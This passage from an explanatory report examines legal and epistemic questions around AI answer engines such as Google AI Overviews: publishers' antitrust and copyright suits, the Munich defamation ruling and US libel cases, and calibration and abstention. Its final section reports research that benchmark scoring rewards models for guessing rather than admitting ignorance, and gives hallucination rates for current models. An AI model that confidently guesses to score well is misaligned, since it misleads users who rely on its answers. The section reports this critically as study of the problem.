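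Google denied that it had ever had a deal with publishers to exchange content for visits. MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026) quotes the company calling the supposed deal "unspoken, unwritten". MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg's US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025) reports that Google had argued in the Chegg case that websites decide for themselves whether to make their pages available. Google also argued that AI Overviews improve search and are not a separate product. At the hearing, according to Search Engine Journal, its lawyers called the exchange a "vague historical course of dealing".

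This defence has considerable merit. A search engine that had to negotiate terms with every website could not cover the web. Google also showed extracts, including featured snippets, long before AI Overviews. If every such change broke a deal with publishers, publishers could veto changes to the results page, including those that readers like. American courts are also reluctant to make even a monopolist do business on terms that a judge would have to set and supervise.

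Penske replied that it accepted that Google could develop AI products but objected to the condition that publishers supply the material for free. Google's answer that publishers can leave its index is weak. Emmerich Newspapers, a Mississippi publisher that brought a similar case, received 0.17% of its traffic from DuckDuckGo and 0.15% from Brave, its two largest search engine sources after Google. A publisher in that position can refuse Google only by giving up nearly all its visitors from search.

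### "An expectation is not an agreement"

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. When deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law. Mehta therefore did not decide whether AI Overviews reduce visits to websites.

Mehta rejected the reciprocal dealing claim because it requires an agreement. *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that the publishers had described no negotiated terms, commitments or messages in which both sides accepted a deal. Google had never promised them any particular amount of traffic. Mehta wrote that they had only an "expectation" of visits if they made their content available for free, and "an expectation is not an agreement". *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of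 Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) reports that he added that this is "simply how a general search engine works".

The other claims failed too. Tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another, requires two separate products, and the publishers had not shown that there were two. Their definition of the market was too vague to support a claim of attempted monopolisation. Mehta did not examine the state-law claims. These details come from a Japanese trade publication's summary, *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026).

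The ruling shows a difficulty in the publishers' position. To accuse Google of breaking a bargain, they had to show that one existed, but the old arrangement had worked for years without anyone needing to write it down. The lack of negotiation seems a weaker reason to exempt Google's newer condition, that publishers must accept AI use or leave search, from the law, because a company with enough power can impose terms without negotiating. This is Penske's strongest argument, and an appeal would probably have to concentrate on it.

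Mehta expressed sympathy for journalists and educators whose content Google "takes and repurposes without compensation". But he thought antitrust law can't take the place of legislation when innovation causes economic harm (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' association Digital Content Next, replied that publishers had raised the same harm in the government's case against Google and had sued on their own when that case did not address it.

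### The earlier ruling and the appeals

In March, Mehta had dismissed a similar lawsuit brought by Emmerich and by Helena World Chronicle, the publisher of a small Arkansas newspaper. Tobitt (2026) reports Mehta's reasons in *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*. The two companies were not the right parties to sue over an alleged monopoly in search, because they had lost money as news publishers. They also failed to show that Google dominated online news. Their estimate that Google had a 66% share counted every visit to Google and YouTube as a visit for news, an inference Mehta called "utterly fanciful".

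The March ruling matters for Penske because Mehta rejected the publishers' tying argument, which was that Google made search traffic conditional on their supplying content for AI. He wrote that this looked more like the sale of one product in return for the supply of another. That is close to reciprocal dealing, the theory he then rejected in September for lack of an agreement. Together, the two decisions leave publishers with few ways to fit their complaint into existing antitrust law, at least before this judge.

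Higher courts could rule differently. The Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now* reports that the publisher of the Helena World said in March that his group might appeal, and Chegg and Penske had the right to appeal the September decision. The US government and Google are appealing in the original search case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins, publishers could lose the monopoly finding on which their own cases rely. If the government wins, that finding would stand, but the agreement would still be missing.

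### What Britain requires of Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has given publishers part of what the American court refused. The CMA had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets it impose proportionate rules on the company without first proving that Google broke competition law or that an agreement existed.

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) took effect as a decision on 3 June 2026. It applies to content from anyone who publishes on the web, so it covers the tips column as well as national newspapers. Google must:

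- let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and out of its AI services beyond search, such as the Gemini assistant
- let them refuse the use of their content for training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model)
- not punish those who refuse, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary results
- credit publishers properly in AI-generated results, with clear links
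- explain in plain language how it uses their content, and supply data on how people engage with that content in AI features

The ban on ranking sites lower for refusing is essential, because the freedom to refuse would be of little use if it made a site harder to find. Computer Weekly reports that a site could previously opt out of AI Overviews only by withdrawing from traditional results. Google did offer a setting that kept a page's text out of overviews, but the setting also removed the extract under the page's ordinary link, making the link less attractive.

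The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let publishers withhold single pages. Until then, publishers can withhold whole directories, such as every recipe on a site. Control over single pages would let a newspaper protect one costly investigation and leave its routine reports in the answers. Google began showing website owners their clicks from AI features on 1 December, two days before the deadline, which suggests that the rule was a factor.

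The CMA expects that the power to refuse will put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google", but it did not set a price for content. The British Copyright Council, which represents rights holders, cautiously welcomed the decision under the title *Tender steps in the right direction*.

### The investigation in Brussels

Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control* reports that a group of publishers and advertisers complained about AI Overviews to the British and EU authorities in July 2025. That December, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google abuses a dominant position by using publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse and still appear in search. This is close to Penske's complaint, but under EU law a dominant company can abuse its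 position by imposing unfair terms on its own, without any agreement.

Opening an investigation does not mean the Commission has found that Google did anything wrong, and the Commission has no deadline for finishing one. If it finds a breach, it can order Google to change its practices and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Copyright and the cases against Perplexity

Mehta's decision did not address copyright, which protects how an author expresses facts but not the facts themselves. An answer that states in its own words that the manual recommends descaling every three months takes only a fact, while one that reproduces three paragraphs of the tips column takes the expression. An engine may also copy whole pages when it stores them in an index or puts them in a prompt, even if none of the wording reaches the reader. Courts therefore have to consider both these internal copies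 and the text that the engine displays.

| Case | Filed | Main legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones and the New York Post v. Perplexity | October 2024, New York | Does the engine infringe copyright by copying articles into its index and by giving answers that replace them? Does it misuse the newspapers' trademarks when it attributes invented text to them? |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster v. Perplexity | September 2025, New York | The same questions, applied to reference works and definitions |
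| New York Times v. Perplexity | December 2025, New York | The same questions, including for articles behind a paywall |
| Like Company v. Google | Referred by a Hungarian court to the EU Court of Justice in April 2025 | Does a chatbot's answer that partly matches a news article make that article available to the public? Is training a form of copying, and does an exception allow it? |

At the end of 2025, none of the four had produced a ruling on whether the copying was lawful. That August, the New York court had refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California, but that decision was about where the case should be heard.

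In the three American cases, much depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Answer engines are most vulnerable on market effect, because an answer can replace the page it came from. An appeals court recently upheld a win for Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, against Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher's material to train a competing product, Abu-Fadel reports. The ruling may encourage publishers, but Ross did not run an answer engine, and the ruling does not bind the court in New York.

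Perplexity answers that nobody owns facts. It has said that it indexes and cites web pages rather than scraping them to build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). The strongest form of this argument is about the freedom to report. Newspapers repeat one another's discoveries every day, often with less prominent credit than a numbered link. If the first outlet to publish a fact could charge everyone who repeated it, readers would find it harder to learn about public events, and only large companies could afford to run an answer engine.

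The argument for a right to restate the news is persuasive for short answers in the engine's own words. It is weaker for long passages that follow an article closely and for the copies stored inside the system. It doesn't apply to false attribution, because an invented sentence is not a fact that anyone reported. It therefore doesn't cover the unsourced quotations that Perplexity gave the BBC about the strike in Birmingham.

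The Hungarian case depends on a different rule. EU law gives press publishers a right over online uses of their articles, but lets anyone link to them and reproduce "individual words or very short extracts". The judges may have to decide how much of an article a chatbot can repeat under that exception.

### What publishers can accept or refuse

While these cases continue, publishers can choose among several controls and deals:

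| Option | What it does for money | What it does for credit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Google's index | Gives up all visits from Google search | Removes every link to the site |
| Block Google-Extended, the setting for Gemini | Brings no payment, but keeps visits from search | Removes the site from Gemini's answers, though AI Overviews can still cite it |
| Opt out of AI features in search | Brings no payment, but may help in negotiations | Keeps ordinary links and removes citations in written answers |
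| License content to Google | Brings payment on private terms | Depends on the contract |
| Join Perplexity's revenue-sharing scheme | Brings a share of subscription income | Counts citations towards the payment |

About 400 publishers, including the Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times, have joined Google's News AI licensing pilot, according to Google (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Google is also reportedly testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Perplexity announced Comet Plus, its scheme for paying publishers, in August 2025, with an initial fund of $42.5 million. It promised publishers 80% of the subscription revenue, divided according to visits, citations in answers and use by AI agents.

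A publisher may gain little by opting out alone. If the tips column withdrew, Google could still write an overview from the manual and the shop's page. In the experiment that hid overviews, the top ordinary result got about half as many clicks below an overview as without one. If the column were the top result, opting out alone would not recover those clicks, and the column would also lose any clicks on its citation. It could recover them only if so many other sites withdrew that Google stopped writing the overview.

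Whether publishers get the better deals the CMA hopes for therefore depends on what they can withhold. Google can't easily replace a newspaper's exclusive investigation, but it can get instructions for descaling a coffee machine from other sites. Those sites would have to withhold their content together, which competition law often restricts. Licences are likely to go mainly to large news organisations for the same reason. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, cites a view that the September ruling leaves publishers few options beyond such deals, which would suit the well-known ones best.

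### Which remedies would help readers trace a claim?

Paying publishers does not by itself give readers better citations. The Tow Center found that AI search tools could miscite even publishers that had licensed content to the companies that make the tools. A contract could require correct headlines, dates and links to the original article, but readers can't tell what the company has promised if the terms are private.

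Damages for copying could even make the claims in an answer harder to trace. The easiest way to avoid copying an author's expression is to reword it more heavily, which makes the sentence harder for readers to match to the source page. Trademark suits carry a similar risk. An engine can stop attributing invented statements to the New York Times by checking its quotations, which would help readers, but it can also do so just by naming newspapers less often.

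Opt-outs protect publishers but may send readers to worse sources. If a newspaper withdraws from AI Overviews and another site has rewritten its story, the answer may cite the rewrite, as happened with paywalled Canadian news. The reader would then have no link to the original story. Engines could reduce this harm by following the rewrite's links and naming the original newsroom, if the opt-out allows them to mention it.

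Of the remedies, the British attribution rule helps readers most directly because it requires clear links in the answer itself. But a clear link can still lead to a page the system found after writing the sentence. The CMA could solve much of this problem by requiring Google to distinguish the pages its model used from those it added later as support.

Paying publishers according to their contribution could help in the same way. Abu-Fadel reports that Google is testing payments to publishers whose content "significantly contributes" to some AI answers. To do this, Google has to estimate which sites shaped which answer. It could show readers the same estimate beside the citations, so that someone asking about vinegar would know whether the advice came mostly from the manufacturer's manual or from the shop. The estimate might be rough, and a monthly payment doesn't require Google to work out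 where each sentence came from. But the payments would give Google a financial reason to record where its answers come from, and publishers a reason to check that record.

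## Who is responsible when an answer is false?

A company that finds a false claim about itself in a newspaper can sue the newspaper. If it finds the same claim in a library book, it would normally sue the author or publisher rather than the library. Courts could treat an answer engine either way, depending on whether they think it makes statements of its own or only passes on what others wrote. Google prefers the second description, maintaining that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The courts' choice affects how much responsibility for a mistake falls on the engine's operator, the source's author, and the reader who believed it.

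### Can a search engine tell anyone anything?

In *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool*, the philosopher Simpson (2012) treats a search engine as an instrument and describes it as a "surrogate expert". Someone with a question often doesn't know whom to ask, and the engine acts like a knowledgeable friend who suggests the right people. Simpson proposes judging search engines by their timeliness, how well they put authoritative sources first, and their objectivity, which he thinks personalised results threaten.

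An instrument can be unreliable, but it can't lie or break a promise. If a kitchen thermometer gives the wrong temperature, the manufacturer may be responsible for selling a bad thermometer, and the cook for not noticing that the meat was raw. If a search engine is treated as an instrument, the company is responsible for the general quality of its results, the author of each page for its content, and the reader for deciding what to believe. That division suits a ranked list better than a written answer, because the engine now answers the question itself instead of directing the reader to sources.

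Other philosophers compare search results to testimony, their term for learning something by being told it. Narayanan and De Cremer (2022), in *Google Told Me So!*, argue that people behave as if the algorithm were asserting whatever it puts at the top of the list. They call this "bent testimony". If they are right, a search company has some of a witness's duties to its users, even when it shows only links. Users share the responsibility because they can learn to rely less on the algorithm.

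A written answer looks more like testimony than a list does, because it consists of sentences that can be true or false. But asserting something may take more than producing such a sentence. A person who asserts that a shop is open vouches for that claim, and others can blame her if the shop is shut. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and those it deals with can sanction it. They think that language models trained to be correct may meet the first condition but fail the second. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) call what machines produce "quasi-testimony", which can work like testimony under some conditions but doesn't come from a being with moral worth.

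Even if a machine can't assert anything, someone may still be responsible for a false statement it produces. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argues that law or convention can assign responsibility for artificial speech to someone other than the system that produced it, which he calls "proxy speech". People already do this with simpler machines. When a bank's computer sends a customer a letter about a missed payment, the bank has told her that she missed it, even if no employee read the letter. Google can be responsible for an AI Overview in the same way, whether or not the model understands what it wrote.

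### The Munich ruling

Munich Regional Court I (2026) took a similar approach on 28 May. The claimants were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary GeraMond. On 20 January, someone searched for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, another overview added that the company sent unexpected bills after phone calls.

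The engine had confused the publishers with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews no longer contained the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

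Google argued in court that it was at most indirectly responsible, because it only displayed other people's information automatically. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act only once it receives specific notice of an obvious violation. Nobody could expect a search company to check every page before listing it, and people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without search engines. Google added that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation, and that real customers had criticised the publishers online.

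The Munich judges held Google directly responsible. The overview did more than show links, since it answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. A search company can't contact the author of every page, but Google could at least have compared the overview with the pages it was based on. People also don't need overviews to use the internet, since ordinary results already make the amount of information manageable.

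The judges also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue whoever wrote the linked pages, because those pages had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, they might have had no effective claim against Google either. This is the most persuasive part of the reasoning, because it doesn't depend on whether machines can assert things. Google also could not rely on the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that store other people's content, because the false link between the companies was not other people's content.

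A 2013 ruling on autocomplete was a more promising precedent for Google. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for the search terms it suggests, but normally had to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich judges distinguished that case on the grounds that a suggested term is part of a question, whereas an overview gives an answer.

### How far the ruling goes

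The ruling also covers accusations that Google might have taken from customer reviews rather than invented, such as that nobody answered the publishers' phone. The judges held that Google had made these claims its own by turning them into new sentences, and that it therefore had to show they were true. A few reviews by unknown users were not enough proof. An engine that turns complaints about a restaurant into a flat statement that its food is unsafe could also have to prove that statement. It would probably run less legal risk if it wrote that three reviewers had reported falling ill.

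The judges also left open whether Google is liable for every false overview from the moment it appears. They considered that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained. They did reject the idea that Google could ignore a complaint unless the violation was obvious.

German law strongly protects opinions, and the judges classed the claim about dubious business practices as an opinion. But they gave Google's free speech interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it expressed nobody's conviction. Nickel's idea of proxy speech reconciles this with their finding that the overview was Google's own statement, since a company can be responsible for a sentence that nobody in the company believes.

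The judges refused, however, to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown it was false. The order is an interim injunction, backed by a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no damages, and the publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault to obtain it.

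In June, Google said it planned to appeal and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force. Other German courts need not follow a regional court's ruling. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with a second recent decision and concludes that the two courts took different approaches, although both considered whether the output should count as the provider's own statement. The question also arises outside defamation. Berlin Regional Court II (2026) dealt with a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI-generated answers about imitations of its scents.

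### Does Section 230 cover text that the engine writes?

American law starts with broader protection for online services. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. So if a user posts a libel on a forum, the user is liable but the forum is not.

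Section 230 protects ordinary search results even when they mislead. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court considered a Google result that placed a man's name right after words about a case of indecency with a child. The name and those words came from neighbouring entries in a list of court decisions, and the man had nothing to do with the crime. His claim failed because Google had only shortened and displayed someone else's text. The harm resembled that in the Munich case, but every word in the Google result came from the source page.

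The model writes the sentences in an AI Overview. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Eugene Volokh, a law professor who studies free speech, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* takes the same view, but its author appears to represent a man suing Google.

The statute covers anyone who helps to create the information, and an engine arguably does so when it removes the signs of a joke. The overview that advised people to eat rocks took that advice from The Onion. A court might still treat the overview much like an extract, on the argument that an engine adds nothing important when it faithfully restates a page. That argument fails when no page contains the claim.

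### Wolf River Electric and other American cases

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over a false claim about the company. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the company tried and failed to correct the error with Google's own tools before suing.

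According to the complaint, Google cited numerous sources, but none contained the accusation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who withdrew from a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the accusation was false. Wolf River first estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will have to show that the overviews caused the losses.

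No court has yet decided whether Google defamed Wolf River. Google tried to move the case to federal court but filed its notice 87 days after receiving the complaint, past the 30-day limit. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts. The Volokh Conspiracy calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier suits over AI errors, because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business.

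In the United States, public figures face a higher barrier because they must prove "actual malice", meaning that those responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. This test is hard to apply to a language model, since no employee sees most answers before they appear. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is trying to meet it by showing that Google knew about the problem. His suit lists 22 statements made by Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He had complained publicly in 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements.

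On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. This was a limited victory for Starbuck, since Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that. Her opinion doesn't address Section 230 either.

Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak, such as a chatbot's statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately designed it to be biased. A chatbot that invents criminal convictions may also invent facts about itself. Adams allowed these claims to proceed only because nobody had yet examined the evidence. The letters are more promising, because they could show that people at Google knew of specific falsehoods and did nothing. But Adams had not seen their contents,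 and Starbuck will have to prove that the people responsible for the outputs knew they were false.

OpenAI won a similar case in May 2025, when a Georgia judge ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host about whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation. As Adams explains, that ruling came after both sides had gathered evidence. That evidence showed that the user had received warnings about errors and that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the claim. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false.

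In Canada, the musician Ashley MacIsaac has sued over an AI Overview that falsely tied him to criminal offences. Search Engine Journal reports that, in the suit, he blames the overview for a cancelled concert.

### Do notices, citations and links excuse the company?

A general notice that AI can make mistakes is accurate but gives the reader little help, because the same notice appears on right and wrong answers. Li and Aral found that Google's explanation of AI Overviews did not change trust on average, which suggests that such general information has little effect. The notice in the Georgia case mattered partly because of who read it and how. In Munich, the judges found no sign in the overview itself that it might be unreliable. Adams declined to rule on Google's notices until she knows what they stated and who saw them.

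Google also can't easily promote overviews as a way to save time and then cite the notice to argue that no sensible person would rely on one without checking. The Munich judges observed that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and opened every link.

Citations are a better defence when the answer reports its sources accurately and names them. They then give the reader someone else to question. They don't help when the cited page never made the claim, as Wolf River alleges and as the Munich judges found. Responsibility should depend partly on where the error arose:

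| Origin of the false claim | Example | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| No source contains it | The accusations of fraud in Munich that came from merging companies | The engine's company |
| The source is right, but the engine misread it | Yo-Yo Ma's missing induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame | The engine's company |
| The source is an obvious joke | Advice to eat rocks | The engine's company, since the author did not mean it seriously |
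| The source is deliberately false | The manipulated overviews that the FBI alleges helped a romance fraud | The deceiver, and the engine's company if it failed to take reasonable precautions |
| The source is an honest mistake | A museum's website gives the wrong opening hours | Mainly the museum |

This division is a moral judgement, and courts may draw the lines elsewhere. But it shows why neither "speaker" nor "conduit" fits every answer. The same overview can contain one sentence from a reliable page and another the model made up.

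The user's ability to check an answer is the weakest defence when the false statement is about someone else. The publishers in Munich could not make strangers open the links, and readers click on a cited source in only about 1% of visits. Even checking may not repair the damage, as when Wolf River's customer heard the company's side and still cancelled. The Munich judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can defame someone even if the article inside corrects the impression.

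The defence is stronger when the reader is the one who suffers. Someone who ruins a coffee machine with vinegar could reasonably have opened the visible link to the manual. The defence is much less convincing for the liver patient who saw a normal range without the context needed to interpret it, because opening the source might not have revealed that anything was missing.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

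Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, so a reader whom an overview misleads about a medicine would need a different kind of claim. In a comparable case, *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU Court of Justice considered a newspaper article that recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product under European product liability law. Other kinds of claim may succeed, but the reader usually has to prove carelessness and that the answer caused the harm.

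*Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposes a broader duty for companies that provide language models. It addresses "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. A single answer may do too little damage for anyone to sue, but the paper argues that millions of them could gradually degrade shared knowledge. A wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum is trivial by itself, but it becomes more serious if other pages copy it and later answers cite those pages.

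Wachter and her co-authors examined European law and found only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth. They propose a new duty, drawing on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on the German autocomplete case. It would require companies to reduce careless speech and align their models better with the truth through open, democratic processes. The duty would cover how companies build and run their systems, so a single wrong answer would not necessarily breach it.

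An obvious objection to a legal duty to give true answers is that someone would have to decide what is true. This is easy for the year a museum opened and much harder for a disputed medical treatment or a political question. Democratic participation could make the process more legitimate, but a majority can be wrong about a fact. A government could also use the duty to suppress answers it dislikes. In the United States, a general duty would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

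Enforcement would be difficult too. Studies differ so much on how well the claims in AI Overviews are supported that a company could pass or fail a legal threshold depending on which test the regulator chose. Strict penalties might also lead companies to withdraw useful answers, and small firms would find the checks harder to afford than Google would.

A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. The law could require companies to compare each factual claim with the page they cite for it, and to investigate specific complaints promptly. Neither task requires an official version of the truth, and the Munich judges thought that Google could do the first. Such a duty might have prevented the false accusations against the Munich publishers and, if its complaint is right, those against Wolf River. It would not have stopped the advice to eat rocks, which matched its source, or health advice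 that leaves out an essential warning. To catch those errors, someone has to judge whether the source is right and complete, so much of the dispute over who decides would remain.

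## When should an answer engine express doubt or decline to answer?

An engine often can't tell whether its sources are right and complete. It can still avoid misleading people by expressing doubt, or by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Suppose someone asks whether vinegar is safe for their coffee machine. The engine could have three different reasons for doubt:

| Reason for doubt | Example | What the reader could do about it |
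|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure | The manual's warning about vinegar might apply to this machine or to an older one | Open the manual and read the warning |
| The sources are weak | Only one forum post mentions this machine | Ask the manufacturer |
| The sources disagree | The manual warns against vinegar, but a tips column recommends it | Compare the two and decide which to trust |

A confidence score of 60% could mean any of these, so it wouldn't tell the reader what to do next. A score could also be misleadingly high if it reflected only the model's certainty that it had understood the forum post, because the post itself is poor evidence. Telling the reader that the answer is "based on one forum post" would be more useful than any number.

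People also disagree about what such a number means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users, all under 30. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, which would make a further check seem pointless. Several switched between meanings during the interview. The interviews show that a percentage without an explanation is ambiguous, though the sample is too small and narrow to show how common each reading is.

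### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Suppose an engine gives 200 answers, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if the engine is well calibrated | Right, if it is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The overconfident engine overstates its chance of being right by 20 points on answers it marks 90% and by 10 points on answers it marks 60%, so its average calibration error is 15 points.

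*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured a much larger calibration error in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had to pick puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The model assigned its choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% were right. Asking it separately how likely each piece was to be the right one gave a more realistic average of 55% and cut the calibration error from 44 points to 15.

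The new score was hardly better at separating right choices from wrong ones, though. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, both scores reached about 0.65. An engine that gets 53% of its answers right could be perfectly calibrated by marking every answer "53% confident", but that wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a well-calibrated model that predicts text well will still produce some falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. This is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their result implies that a model with no further training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Further training reduces such errors but often makes the model less well calibrated. A model can also avoid them by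 declining to answer.

### When does answering pay?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and silence earns 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

The average score from answering is above 0 only if p is more than 0.75. An engine with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. The rule depends on good calibration. The overconfident engine in the example would answer whenever its confidence was 90%, although it is right only 70% of the time in those cases and should decline.

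A different penalty gives a different threshold. For a threshold t, the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t):

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Most current tests of language models give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting a confidence threshold for answering and deducting more for wrong answers as the threshold rises. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.

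Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer. Suppose a cautious model and a reckless one each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The cautious model declines the other 40, while the reckless model guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the reckless model wins by 70 points to 60, so developers who use ordinary test scores to decide which version of a model to keep will tend to keep the reckless one. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the reckless model scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the cautious model still has 60.

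Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth could give partial credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented details. They doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to that penalty.

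Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still gain by guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. But the argument doesn't show how much guessing the tests cause, which would require training similar models under both scoring rules. Developers can also train a model to admit ignorance, whatever the benchmarks reward.

### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions called AA-Omniscience. When the firm launched it, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as:

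wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The rate therefore covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. In autumn 2026 the leading models differed greatly:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
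| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The OpenAI figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude figure is from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The settings differed, with the OpenAI and Anthropic models running at their maximum reasoning effort and the Gemini models at "high". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, but more than a year after it was published, the company's newest models were still guessing on most of the questions they couldn't answer.

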